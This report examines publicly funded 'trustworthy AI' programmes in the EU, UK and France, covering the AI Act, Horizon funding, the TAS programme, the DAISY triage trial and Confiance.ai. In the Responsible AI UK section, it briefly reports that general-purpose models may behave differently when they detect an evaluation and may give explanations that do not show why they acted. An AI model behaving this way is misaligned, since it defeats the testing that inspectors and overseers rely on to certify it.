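The EU postponed the high-risk rules mainly because the technical standards were late and several countries had not set up the authorities to enforce the rules. Lawmakers also feared a large rise in costs, according to the text published by the Council of the EU (2026). The standards matter because a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then a second one in August. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in preparation.

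The European Commission states on its *AI Act* web page that the law "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer", but the rules for high-risk systems only take effect in 2027 and 2028.

Two of the amendments affect robots. Lawmakers moved machinery to a different part of the Act, so most of the Act's requirements for robots that count as machines will take effect through the EU's separate machinery law, by August 2028. They also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps to decide whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk. A component has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger. A component whose failure endangers people still counts, whatever the provider intended. The maker of the care-home robot might describe its reminders as a convenience, but the wrong tablet can harm a resident, so the second part of the definition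 should cover the reminder function.

The amendment kept the promotion of uptake as a purpose of the Act but weakened a duty to educate the people who work with AI. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, without having to guarantee that anyone reaches a given level.

### The research money

In the White Paper, the Commission also said that Europe's AI research centres were too scattered to compete with the best in the world, and it wanted them to concentrate on sectors where Europe could become "a global champion". From September 2020, Horizon 2020 paid about €50 million for four networks of excellence that linked universities, institutes and companies: AI4Media, ELISE, HumanE-AI-Net and TAILOR. TAILOR worked on the scientific foundations of trustworthy AI, by which its members largely meant combining machine learning with logical reasoning and optimisation.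 A further call paid for expanding these networks. The Aristotle University of Thessaloniki advertised it to its researchers in *A human-centred and ethical development of digital and industrial technologies 2022* (2022).

The Commission also wanted the private sector to be "fully involved in setting the research and innovation agenda". In 2021 it formed a partnership on AI, data and robotics with an association that included the robotics industry body from SPARC, and each side pledged to invest €1.3 billion. Companies are useful advisers because they know much about where their systems fail. But they also want to sell those systems, so they have little reason to propose a study whose findings might discourage hospitals from buying them.

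Horizon Europe put much of its AI research under the heading "Leadership in AI based on trust", according to a 2024 funding topic on CORDIS, and referred applicants to the HLEG's seven requirements. The results that officials said they expected varied a lot from one topic to the next:

| Year | Topic | One of the expected outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Gender, race and other biases in AI | "Increased availability and deployment of unbiased and bias-preventing AI solutions" |
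| 2022 | AI for human empowerment | "Trustworthy hybrid decision-support systems" |
| 2026 | Access to and use of data | "Agile regulatory processes, cross-border compliance and interoperability, transparency and trust" |

The 2021 line comes from *Tackling gender, race and other biases in AI*, a call copied on the website of Ideal-ist, a network that advises applicants. To satisfy that line, a team would have to make AI less biased and then get companies to deploy the result.

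The 2022 line, reproduced in Ideal-ist's *AI for human empowerment*, is about the quality of the system and does not mention users' attitudes, but the longer description of the same topic in CORDIS's *AI for human empowerment* does. In it, officials called good interaction between people and AI "key for acceptance and democratisation of AI". They wanted methods that would tell users what level of performance to expect and how confident to be in it, which is what people need to calibrate their trust. The same sentence ends with "perceived trust and fairness". A team could therefore apply whether it helped nurses to see when a system was likely to be wrong or helped them to feel better about it.

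A 2023 EU research topic funded large trials. CORDIS's *Large Scale pilots on trustworthy AI data and robotics* states, "To assure safety and human acceptance trust is mandatory". Trust may well be necessary for acceptance, but it does not make anything safe. The text more sensibly proposes to promote uptake by testing the systems and improving their robustness and performance. Ideal-ist's *Large Scale pilots on trustworthy AI data and robotics* lists strengthening the EU's "ecosystem" of excellence and innovation in AI, data and robotics as the first expected outcome.

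The 2026 line comes from a summary for applicants on GOV.SI, the Slovenian government's website. Trust is the last word in a list about making regulation quicker and cheaper to comply with, and another expected outcome is greater competitiveness. Applicants would have to guess whose trust officials meant and what those people were supposed to trust.

By then the Commission's priorities had shifted. The European Commission's *Cluster 4* (2025), a planning document for 2026 and 2027, lists three core areas: closing the innovation gap with technologies "geared towards deployment", helping industry to decarbonise and compete, and reducing dependence on other countries. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027* (2025) followed in December 2025. EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 307m artificial intelligence and related technologies calls* (2026) reports that the first two calls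 were worth €307.3 million, of which €221.8 million was for an initiative on trustworthy AI services, data services and strategic autonomy. This figure does not show how much will go towards finding out whether an AI system deserves trust.

Funded projects show how broadly researchers interpret the label "trustworthy AI". *EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI* (2026), from HaDEA, the EU agency that manages many of these grants, introduces six projects. TURING, for instance, is simply an attempt to make accurate models of turbulence and weather that obey the laws of physics. TRUMAN aims "to increase user trust" and plans to do so largely by making AI harder to attack and by protecting privacy. FAITH is developing a way to assess AI systems throughout their development and use, with trials in seven fields, including robotics and care for older people. *Fostering Artificial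 Intelligence Trust for Humans*, a page by ISTI-CNR, an Italian institute that takes part in FAITH, criticises most developers for still judging a system mainly by its performance and neglecting to check its other qualities.

These projects are much closer to engineering than Robotics4EU was. Applicants had to promise uptake or acceptance in their proposals, but most of the work they describe is on the machine.

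### What THEMIS 5.0 measures

THEMIS 5.0 is a Horizon Europe project, partly funded by Britain, on AI that helps people make decisions. It runs trials in hospitals, ports and newsrooms. Ruston McAleer and Borotis, who work for two of the organisations involved, explain that the researchers first asked users what they would need to know before relying on a model. Doctors wanted high accuracy overall. Port operators worried that a model might become unstable when conditions changed, or might favour certain ships or companies. Journalists had noticed that accuracy differed between languages.

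The researchers measure accuracy in three ways: over all cases, for particular groups, and for individual cases. The last is the most useful for calibration. A model that classifies 95% of scans correctly still gets some wrong, and a doctor who knows only the average has no reason to doubt one result more than another. One of the project's papers describes a detector that is designed to flag cases the model has probably misclassified. If the detector works, the doctor can trust most of the model's answers and check the doubtful ones.

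Another tool assesses fairness and explains in words whether a difference between groups comes from the data, the model or the circumstances. Doctors asked for this because some differences between patients are medically real. A third tool, Spyderisk, models how a system's surroundings can create risks that accuracy figures do not show.

The "Persona Analyser" is harder to judge. It works out what a user cares about most, for example that a researcher puts fairness before robustness, so that the assessment can take this into account. People need to trust systems for different purposes, so it is reasonable to show a journalist the figures for different languages first. But if the preferences changed the overall verdict, a port manager who cared little about robustness could get a favourable report on a fragile model, even though the danger to ships would be the same.

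Ruston McAleer and Borotis hope that such assessments will help organisations take up AI responsibly. The assessments could just as well lead a hospital to reject a model, which is a good sign. Their article has no result like those from Hertfordshire or the GPT-4.5 experiments to show whether people who see the assessment follow fewer of the model's mistakes.

### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

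In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, a review of research on trust in AI in public services, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) argue that the Commission confused trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk in its 2021 proposal. The proposal banned AI whose risks were "unacceptable" and allowed high-risk systems on the market if the risks that remained after precautions were "acceptable". A system that passed this assessment counted as trustworthy.

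Under the Act, the decision about what is acceptable falls mostly to the developer. For many high-risk systems, companies may check their own compliance instead of using an outside auditor. Lawmakers chose this because developers know their systems best, but developers also have a financial interest in the result. The proposal defined no role for the people about whom an AI system makes decisions.

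The maker of the care-home robot might consider three wrong reminders in ten an acceptable risk because nurses check the tablets. That could be true in a home with plenty of nurses but badly wrong in one with a single nurse on duty at night. The maker may never have visited either home, and neither the nurse nor the residents took part in the decision.

Laux and colleagues also object to the timing. They think trustworthiness has to be maintained through repeated checks, communication and accountability, so nobody can establish it once and for all before a product goes on sale. The objection is right about trustworthiness but a little unfair to the law. A regulator has to either allow a product or not, and allowing it doesn't imply that it will always be safe. The Act also requires makers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, though the 2026 amendment loosened this requirement.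 Under the Council of the EU text, the Commission can no longer impose a common template for monitoring plans and will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027.

The criticism about who decides is more serious, and the delay in the standards strengthens it. Until detailed standards exist, a developer assessing a system relies mainly on the general wording of the law.

### Trust as a resource

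For *The problem with trust*, Krüger and Wilson (2022) read more than 100 publications on trust and AI, including 65 journal articles and 29 government strategies and white papers. They concluded that writers increasingly treat the public's trust as a raw material to be extracted, like data, and pay less attention to whether AI systems deserve it. They attribute this to machine learning's need for large amounts of data, which companies and governments get from people who use their services. People who distrust a service avoid it and so don't supply data.

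One of their examples is a 2018 French government report by the mathematician Cédric Villani, which warned that widespread distrust could curb the development of AI and "all the benefits it could bring". Another is a World Economic Forum report, which suggests that whether people are comfortable with AI "may already be moot" and that we must keep building trust in it. They also cite the title of the Commission's White Paper, in which "excellence and trust" together serve as a seal of quality.

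Krüger and Wilson acknowledge that their sample is selective. They chose publications that discuss AI, society and trust, so they cannot say how common the extractive way of writing is, or whether it became more common. They also found openly coercive statements to be rarer than talk of partnership between people and AI. A study of language cannot show how officials used the money. TRUMAN's promise to increase user trust would reflect badly on the project in such a study, although its researchers spend much of their time defending systems against attack.

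Their economic explanation is also dated. Companies trained the chatbots that became popular after 2022 largely on internet text, and most of the people who wrote it were never asked to trust anyone. The White Paper still fits the description in one respect, because the Commission wanted trust for what it would lead people to do.

### A word without a definition

Bareis found that the EU's rules for AI never define trust, and says this makes the official account of trustworthy AI "slightly circular". The main sign that a system is trustworthy is the company's declaration that it conforms to EU rules, and conformity is supposed to inspire trust because the rules exist to make AI trustworthy. Ultimately, users have to trust the companies and inspectors who do the assessments. Bareis also points out that distrust can be healthy, because suspicious citizens draw attention to bad systems and empty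 promises.

A law can work without defining trust if it states clearly enough what companies must do, such as keep records or meet accuracy requirements. The lack of a definition is a bigger problem in research funding, because experts who score a proposal against the outcome "transparency and trust" have no agreed way to judge whether the team would deliver it.

### Can certification make trust reasonable?

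Ho and Caals (2024) make a strong case for the Act in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*. People do not have time to investigate every system they depend on, and a patient could not audit a hospital's software even if she tried. On their reading, the Act divides the work of checking among developers, users and authorities. It also provides "proxies of trustworthiness", which are requirements whose fulfilment gives outsiders some assurance that a system will not harm them. Trusting a system can then be reasonable even for someone who knows little about it.

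This answers part of Bareis's complaint about circularity. We trust a pharmacist's tablets because of a system of testing and inspection that we have never seen, and we are mostly right to. But Ho and Caals do not think paperwork is enough. In their example, people might still distrust a healthcare facility with complete, up-to-date procedures if they doubted that the staff followed them or cared about patients. They also accept that the usual proxies will not be adequate for new systems still on trial with real users, where the people involved have to build trust by working together.

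The defence depends on whether the proxies respond to the quality of the product. Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust can be applied to a certificate as well as to a person, by asking whether the robot would lose its certificate if someone secretly made it worse. It would if inspectors regularly compared the robot's reminders with the medication charts, but not if they looked only at how the company manages its documents. The only standard published so far concerns quality management in the company, so Europe is still building the setting that Ho and Caals describe.

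### Does distrust hold back use?

The rest of the White Paper's argument depends on the claim that people avoid AI because they do not trust it. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, with the accountancy firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Sixty-six per cent said they used AI with some regularity, and 46% were willing to trust it. Even if everyone willing to trust AI also used it, 20% of respondents, or about three in ten users, used it without being willing to trust it.

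The gap is wider among programmers, who know more than most people about software. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a technical advice website for programmers, 84% of respondents used AI tools for their work or planned to, but only 33% trusted the tools' accuracy and 46% distrusted it. A year earlier, 76% used the tools or planned to and 31% distrusted their accuracy, so both use and distrust rose. Gillespie and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 17 countries they had also surveyed before ChatGPT came out in 2022, where people became less trusting as more of them used AI.

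These figures refute the strong version of the premise, that people will not use AI unless they trust it, but not the weaker version, that more people would use it, or use it for more things, if they trusted it more. A programmer who distrusts an AI tool may let it write a test but not a payment system. Using a tool while doubting its accuracy is also sensible for someone who checks the output. The surveys asked about trust in fairly general terms, so O'Neill's question, "To do what?", applies to every percentage above.

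Some evidence supports the weaker version. In the Melbourne survey, people in emerging economies were more willing to trust AI than people in advanced ones (57% compared with 39%) and were also more likely to use it. The American surveys by Choung and colleagues also support it.

But such correlations do not show whether trust leads to use or use leads to trust. Something else may also increase both, such as being young or having an employer who provides AI tools and praises them. Comparisons between countries are even weaker evidence, because the people in a country who trust AI may not be the ones who use it.

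Laux and colleagues report that, in research on attitudes to risk, trust in institutions correlates closely with accepting a technology's risks, but the direction of cause is unclear. People may accept the risks because they trust the regulator, or they may already like the technology and therefore both trust the regulator and play down the risks. In the first case, the AI Act could increase uptake only if people trusted the Act itself. In the second, uptake would depend on how well AI turned out in practice.

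To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could randomly assign hospitals to two groups, give both the same AI tool, and truthfully tell only one group that the tool had passed an independent test. They could then compare how much each group used the tool and how many of its mistakes they followed. Dorsch and Deroy's labelling experiment came closest to this and found no significant effect on intended use, but it used imaginary cars.

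Companies also face more practical obstacles to adopting AI than a lack of trust. In a survey of European firms that the Commission published five months after the White Paper, 57% reported difficulty in hiring people with the right skills and 52% mentioned the cost of adopting AI. The Commission had named skills and investment as well as trust, and research on public trust addresses neither of them.

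Citizens often have no choice about using public services. If a benefits office uses AI to assess claims, a claimant who distrusts it can hardly take her claim elsewhere, so the rate of use doesn't show whether she trusts it. Distrust can still end such a system through protest or the courts. Laux and colleagues mention a Dutch system that looked for welfare fraud in poor neighbourhoods. Campaigners sued, and on 5 February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the system violated the right to private life. The government stopped using it. Two weeks later, the Commission wrote in its White Paper that distrust was holding back the use of AI. It had done so in the Dutch case, where the distrust was justified.

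## The UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme

The UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) research programme began in 2020. It covered driverless cars, drones, robots and software that make decisions with little or no human control. It cost about £33 million, more than ten times as much as Robotics4EU. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes much of the country's public research money, paid for it from its Strategic Priorities Fund. The EPSRC, which had funded the experiment with the faulty robot in Hertfordshire, ran the programme.

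The *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) evaluation* (2026), by the consultancy Technopolis, covers the whole fund. It lists the Ministry of Defence, the Department for Transport and the Cabinet Office's national security staff among the programme's partners. It describes the programme's purpose as enabling trust, ensuring that autonomous systems are "safe, reliable, resilient, and ethical", and helping to "de-risk this emerging technology".

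### How UKRI divided the money

The University of Southampton led a hub that coordinated the programme, with the University of Nottingham and King's College London as partners. King's College London puts the hub's share at £11.7 million, including £4 million for "pump-priming" projects, small grants that let researchers try out an idea. The rest was for research nodes, each a team working on one subject. The call for nodes, which appears in the University of Cambridge's *Trustworthy autonomous systems* (2019), offered up to £20.5 million for seven of them, or about £3 million each over 42 months. In autumn 2020 UKRI announced six:

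| Node | Lead university | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Bristol | Systems whose functions change over time |
| Governance and regulation | Edinburgh | How to regulate machines that make decisions |
| Resilience | York | Systems that can take account of technical and social rules |
| Security | Lancaster | Protecting systems and their users from attack |
| Trust | Heriot-Watt | How people gain, lose and regain trust in a system |
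| Verifiability | Leicester | Checking that a system does what its specification requires |

Responsibility was to be the seventh subject, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh to lead £3.2 million project into the Governance and Regulation*. The hub's page at the University of Southampton refers to only six nodes, but the programme later presented several projects on who is responsible when a machine goes wrong.

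Judging by their titles, five of the six nodes worked mainly on what makes a system trustworthy, and only one on trust. The titles are a rough guide, because other nodes and some of the hub's small projects also studied trust.

### Two aims from the start

The programme's backers wanted both better machines and a public more willing to use them. On 28 October 2020, UKRI announced that the programme would aim at "tearing down barriers that can prevent society from trusting and using" autonomous systems, Research Professional News reported. Such a barrier might be a faulty sensor or a passenger's nervousness, and the two require very different research.

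The University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* quotes two officials on the hub's launch. Nadhim Zahawi, then business minister, called the programme essential for "increasing people's confidence". Anna Angus-Smyth, the EPSRC's head of AI and robotics, said more work on the systems' trustworthiness would reduce the barriers to adopting them. Both wanted people to use the technology, but only Angus-Smyth's argument gives researchers a reason to work on the systems themselves.

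Horizon's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, a page by a research institute at Nottingham unconnected to the EU's Horizon programmes, begins with the damage that public opinion can do to an industry. Its examples include GM crops, which had also worried EU officials, and fracking. Fracking doesn't fit very well because public opinion was not the industry's only problem. The British government halted fracking in England in November 2019 after the regulator found that nobody could reliably predict the tremors it caused.

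The systems promised on the same page would be "trustworthy in principle, and trusted in practice", a phrase the programme used until the end. Assurance and certification would provide evidence of trustworthiness, and the "more subjective lens" of users, industry and the public would provide evidence of trust. This is clearer than the Commission's White Paper, because it separates the two and proposes a way to judge each. But it doesn't explain what researchers should do if they find one without the other. If nobody trusts a trustworthy system, they could reasonably explain it better. The launch announcements do not mention the possibility that people might trust a system that is not trustworthy, in which case the right outcome is less trust, at least until someone repairs it.

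The Trust node was the most open about wanting adoption. The Edinburgh Centre for Robotics' *ECR Staff to lead Research Nodes* gives the node's aim as finding out how to "establish, maintain and repair trust" in order to increase adoption. Repairing trust is good if the fault has been fixed. Otherwise, it works like the apologies of the robot guide in Georgia, which regained people's trust without improving the robot's directions.

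Some people involved did think about calibrating trust. *Trusting Machines?* (Naiseh, Clark and colleagues, 2021) summarises a conference the hub held in mid-2021 with RUSI, a defence think tank. Michael Nix, a scientist at the NHS trust in Leeds, spoke about helping clinicians trust AI advice neither too much nor too little. The research presented there ranged from a method for assuring machine learning to a project on "trust and public acceptance of digital contact tracing".

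### What the Security node found

The Security node studied both machines and attitudes to them, so its work allows a comparison within one team. It involved 34 people at Lancaster and Cranfield universities. These four results come from its final report, TAS-S (2024):

| Question | Method | Result | Could the result have counted against a system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is an unidentified drone trying to do? | Machine learning that takes account of the physics of drone control | 48.28% better than traditional methods | Yes, against the new method |
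| Can an attacker steal the keys that encrypt radio messages? | Design an attack and test it | The attack worked against most current defences | Yes, and it did |
| Does electronic stability control prevent crashes? | Crash statistics and a review of earlier studies | 38% to 77% fewer crashes, depending on the method | Yes |
| What goes with trust in automated systems? | Survey | Trust in regulators, trust in manufacturers, and experience | No |

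The drone result measures an improvement, so an airport cannot tell from it alone how often the method is right. A method that went from 40% to 59% correct would have improved by about as much and would still be wrong 41% of the time.

In the attack on encryption, a hostile panel redirects radio signals so that an eavesdropper can work out the key two devices are using. The researchers then designed new ways of making keys, which resisted this kind of attack in simulations. A buyer could use both findings to decide which products to avoid and what to ask for instead.

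Stability control brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding. The team studied it as part of its work on drivers and trust, which shows that researchers who study trust can also find out whether a technology deserves it. The team cautioned that stability control may not account for the whole decline in crashes, because crashes were already falling before cars had it and the downward trend was weaker afterwards.

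The survey could have shown that people distrust automated systems, but not whether their distrust is justified. It also does not establish whether trust in regulators produces trust in machines, a difficulty Laux and colleagues also found in research on attitudes to risk.

The node's social scientists also ran workshops and focus groups about automated road transport. They concluded that people find these systems threatening because they don't trust them. Participants mentioned a lack of testing, unpredictable conditions such as severe weather, hacking, malfunctions and lost jobs. The final report therefore says that technical advances need "meaningful public engagement" to succeed. But it also describes how the node's engineers got past most current defences, so people had good reason to worry about hacking. Better defences would address that worry, and engagement would help mainly if engineers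 used it to learn which dangers to work on.

### DAISY: from interviews to a hospital

DAISY, the Diagnostic AI System for Robot-Assisted A&E Triage, went further towards real use. Triage means deciding how urgently each patient in an emergency department needs treatment. The patient enters their symptoms and follows instructions for taking their own measurements, such as temperature and blood pressure. Software applies rules devised by a medical expert and produces a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests, which a clinician approves, changes or rejects. DAISY is not for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment.

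Townsend, Plant and colleagues (2023), in *Medical practitioner perspectives on AI in emergency triage*, interviewed nine NHS practitioners in the summer of 2022. DAISY was still under development, so the practitioners had to imagine it. Most liked the idea. The researchers concluded that trust was "a significant driver of use and a potential barrier to adoption", but interviews with nine people who had never used the system are not enough to establish this.

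They also had a language model label the emotions in the transcripts, counting joy and love as +1, surprise as 0, and anger and fear as −1. A high score would mean that staff spoke warmly about DAISY, but a nurse whose fear lowers the score may have noticed a real danger. The practitioners' comments were more useful than the scores. Practitioners stressed how much they depend on empathy and on patients' non-verbal cues, which a touch screen cannot pick up.

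*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) uses DAISY to show how lawyers, ethicists and clinicians can write rules for how a machine should behave, in a form that a computer can check. One rule has DAISY examine a patient within 30 minutes of meeting them, unless the patient is stressed. The software looks for rules that contradict or repeat one another, concerns that no rule covers, and rules so strict that the machine cannot do its job.

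Earlier versions of the software treated the terms in the rules as labels without meaning, so they would have accepted two rules for a low battery, one that mutes all notifications and another that sends a warning. GPT-4 detected this contradiction, but people still have to review its suggestions because it can also report contradictions that don't exist.

This kind of check can show that a design breaks its own rules, but a robot with consistent rules could still misjudge a heart attack. If rules are too strict, Feng and colleagues treat that as a fault to fix in the rules. That will sometimes be right, but if every sensible set of rules prevents a robot from doing its job, perhaps it shouldn't have that job.

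By February 2024, researchers at York had built a replica triage room in a laboratory. The University of York's *Could AI and robotics reduce emergency room waiting time?* (2024) quotes Chiara Picardi, one of the project's leaders, as saying the next stage was to work with patients "to see whether it is something they could accept". An ethics committee approved a hospital study that summer, and the first patients took part at Scarborough Hospital in February 2025. A local hospital charity helped pay for the study.

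*The safety and performance of an automated robotic system (DAISY)* (2024), an entry in the ISRCTN public registry of clinical studies, has a different primary objective from the one its title suggests: to investigate whether patients find DAISY acceptable. The team planned to assess this partly with a five-question satisfaction survey, which measures acceptance rather than acceptability. The primary outcome is only that DAISY produces a report. Agreement between that report and the clinician's opinion is a secondary objective, but none of the entry's outcome measures covers it.

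According to York and Scarborough Teaching Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust's *Scarborough Hospital introduces DAISY, the robot-assisted triage system* (2025), the pilot would assess how DAISY functions and compare its assessment with a clinician's.

The researchers designed the study so that DAISY's mistakes could do little harm. Patients kept their place in the queue, and staff treated them based only on the clinician's diagnosis. Poor agreement with clinicians or low satisfaction could have counted against DAISY, but the entry gives no threshold for either below which the team would advise against using it.

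The sample favoured acceptance because all the patients had agreed to try a robot, were well enough to take part, and could manage the equipment or had a carer who could help. The touch screen worked only in English, although the York team had hoped DAISY would one day speak to patients in their own language.

The study ended on 31 March 2026 with 156 patients, more than the planned 100. That is enough to show whether patients can use the system but not whether it is safe. If DAISY wrote a dangerously wrong report for one patient in 100, a study of this size would still have about a one in five chance of including no such report. According to an earlier version of the ISRCTN entry, the team intended to publish by 30 June 2026. The entry had no results when the registry last updated it in April.

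### What the programme achieved

The programme presented its work in London in March 2024. In the brochure, TAS Hub's *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024), impact director Michael Boniface writes that the programme has shown how autonomous systems can improve lives. His first example is "improving acceptance of autonomy in healthcare". The first patient did not try DAISY in a hospital until a year later. The exhibition's 26 stands also included a robot that helps autistic children understand cause and effect, software for early detection of forest pests, and an AI jazz quartet.

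The nodes reported more specific results. TAS-S lists 62 publications, contributions to an international standard on the ethics of automated vehicles, and an AI security company, Mindgard. The TAS Functionality Node reports, as one of its main findings, that machines able to change their own functions raise problems for the people who specify, verify and regulate them. If this is right, a regulator might reasonably refuse to approve such a machine until someone has solved those problems.

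There is little independent evidence about the programme. UKRI commissioned Technopolis to evaluate the Strategic Priorities Fund, which spent £831 million on 34 programmes. Technopolis wrote eight detailed case studies, none about TAS. Its main report, *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF)* (2026), notes that only five programmes had completed a final impact evaluation by the end of April 2025.

Researchers cited papers from across the fund more often than British papers in general (a field-adjusted score of 1.65 against 1.34). Policy documents also cited them more often than work from other UKRI grants (1.71 against 1.20). But these averages include work on plant diseases and space weather. Even a separate figure for TAS would not show whether any drone or robot had become safer, or whether its users relied on it more sensibly.

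### Responsible AI UK

Gopal Ramchurn, who directed the TAS hub, went on to lead its successor, Responsible AI UK. UKRI has invested £31 million in this five-year programme, according to King's College London's *Responsible AI UK*. In November 2025, Responsible AI UK published a white paper, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on TAS, the French programme Confiance.ai and an international workshop held that April.

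The white paper distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. It also states that more trust is not always better, which the 2020 launch announcements had not taken into account. It warns against using engagement, or how much people use a system, as evidence that the system is trustworthy, because engagement is a poor measure of fairness or accountability.

The white paper adopts the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition of trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a way that others can demonstrate, verify and measure. The demand for evidence is welcome, but the definition works only if stakeholders expect the right things. If a care home asked only that a robot be cheerful, a robot that got three in ten reminders wrong could still meet its expectations.

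The white paper's other main conclusion is that general-purpose models are hard to certify. Inspectors usually certify a machine for an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it should work safely. For a driverless shuttle, this might be one route, in daylight, below a certain speed. A large language model has no such boundary. One user might ask it to draft a letter and the next might ask about chest pain, so a certificate would have to cover uses that nobody has listed.

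These models are also hard to test. The white paper reports that they may behave differently when they detect an evaluation, and that their explanations may not show why they did something. It suggests that AI with a narrower purpose may be more useful and accurate. An inspector could also certify one use of a general model, such as summarising discharge letters in a particular hospital, though the certificate would not apply if staff used the model for diagnosis. Much of the TAS research concerned machines with a fairly definite job, so its methods will transfer best to such specific uses.

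The white paper still reflects the older way of thinking in places. According to one caption, the public still say "Not yet" to robot surgery "despite" a report of a robot that removed pigs' gallbladders with 100% accuracy. That answer seems sensible, given that the robot operated on pigs. The white paper also states that developing AI together with experts makes it more trustworthy, and that the TAS hub had demonstrated this, but a page later it calls for more evaluation of whether this is so.

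Their most practical proposal is that the government should make it compulsory to publish trial results, including what went wrong and why. They cite a report that 11 of 12 AI trials in the British public sector had ended early or been abandoned. A hospital considering a robot like DAISY could then learn from unsuccessful trials.

In January 2026, Responsible AI UK gave close to £200,000 to 11 new projects, about £18,000 each (*RAI UK Awards £200,000 Collaboration Grants*, 2026). It was still publishing commentary in September. In an August post, it recalled that when the programme began, the big question for its work on skills was "one about adoption". Its funder, UKRI, has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI from 2026 to 2030, and the areas it intends to support include explainable AI and systems that keep a human involved.

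## Certification and explanation programmes in France, Germany and the United States

Responsible AI UK's white paper drew on Confiance.ai, a French programme whose name means "trust". Confiance.ai and two other publicly funded programmes, one in Germany and one in the United States, tried to base trust on evidence about a particular system. The French and German researchers developed ways to test AI and document the results for engineers, inspectors and buyers. The American researchers tried to give the person using a system enough information to judge its answers.

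### Confiance.ai

The French state and its industrial partners began Confiance.ai in 2021 with a budget of €45 million for four years. The programme ended in September 2024. Its 13 founding members were nine companies, including Airbus, Renault, Thales and the warship builder Naval Group, and four research organisations. Start-ups and laboratories joined later, bringing the number of partners to almost fifty. The partners worked on AI for critical systems, whose failure can injure people or cause heavy losses.

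*Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024), an announcement by IRT SystemX, the institute that led the programme, quotes two officials on the programme's purpose. Bruno Bonnell, who ran the state investment plan that funded it, wanted to turn French research into industrial leadership and "restore a climate of trust and acceptability" around AI. By "acceptability" he presumably meant acceptance, since a change in public attitudes cannot make a technology deserve to be accepted. Guillaume Avrin, coordinator of the national AI strategy, called trust a prerequisite for society to accept AI. Five years earlier, the HLEG had corrected a very similar sentence by changing "trust" to "trustworthiness".

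The engineers wrote a method that covers a system from design to daily operation, and they built or collected software for tasks such as testing robustness and estimating uncertainty. This work had little to do with public opinion. CEA-List, a research institute that took part, counts 120 published documents and more than 60 software components, 30 of which the programme developed itself.

### From a requirement to evidence

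The method depends on the operational design domain, the conditions in which the makers claim a system works. An accuracy figure means little without these conditions. The care-home robot might be right 99% of the time with tablets from one pharmacy, in good light, for residents who speak clearly. Managers who know these limits can test the robot within them and send a nurse when the pharmacy changes.

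*Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022), from the programme's first year, puts specifying the domain before collecting data and then designing, implementing, evaluating and deploying the algorithm. The order matters because a system that learns from examples has no written rule for what a bad weld looks like. Engineers who have not described the conditions in which the system will operate cannot tell whether their examples cover them.

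To connect requirements to evidence, the engineers used assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system has a required property. IRT Saint Exupéry's *Confiance.AI project deploying AI in the service of critical systems* explains that engineers break the property into parts that are easier to demonstrate. Renault, for example, had an AI system that checks the welds on car frames. An illustrative requirement for such a system, with figures that are not Renault's, is that it misses at most one defective weld in 1,000 for listed types of weld and a fixed range of lighting.

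| Part of the argument | Evidence | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| The test pictures cover the domain | A count of pictures for each weld type and level of light | No pictures of one type in dim light |
| The system misses at most one defect in 1,000 | No misses among 3,000 defective welds it has not seen before | One miss, unless the team then tests more welds |
| Small changes to a picture do not change the verdict | Tests with added blur, glare and dust | A verdict that flips under slight blur |
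| The system passes unfamiliar pictures to a person | Tests with pictures from outside the domain | Confident verdicts on an unlisted weld type |

The figure is 3,000 defective welds because a system that missed one defect in 1,000 would have only about a 5% chance of catching them all. It would be more likely to pass a smaller test. A good factory might take years to produce that many bad welds, so the engineers may have to make them on purpose.

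Such a table is very useful because an inspector can challenge any row. But the people who want approval usually write the argument, and they can easily end up collecting support for a conclusion they already hold. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed it, largely because those involved assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway.

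Renault had already shown that its weld inspection system was feasible, but its quality managers were reluctant to use it at stations where an operator checked quality, especially for critical welds. Confiance.ai responded by evaluating the system's robustness, explanations and monitoring, the first time anyone had done such an evaluation from start to finish. This was a much better response to distrust than an outreach campaign, because the evaluation could have proved the managers right. IRT SystemX does not report how many defects the system missed or whether the managers changed their minds.

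The gas company Air Liquide had a system for counting bottles in stock that made mistakes at night and in rain or snow. Engineers used generative AI to remove rain and snow from the pictures and make night scenes look like day, and precision rose above 98%. This brought the pictures into the system's domain instead of extending the domain. The extra step needs separate tests because the software might also remove bottles from the pictures.

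### The European Trustworthy AI Association

Six of the programme's members spent a year preparing an organisation to look after the results. In September 2025 they founded it in Brussels as the non-profit European Trustworthy AI Association. The association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025) reports that it offers more than 130 guidelines and 50 tools under open-source licences, and made about 30 software releases during the preparatory year. The association also trains engineers and helps its members use the tools. By November 2025 it had more than 30 members, including laboratories in eight countries.

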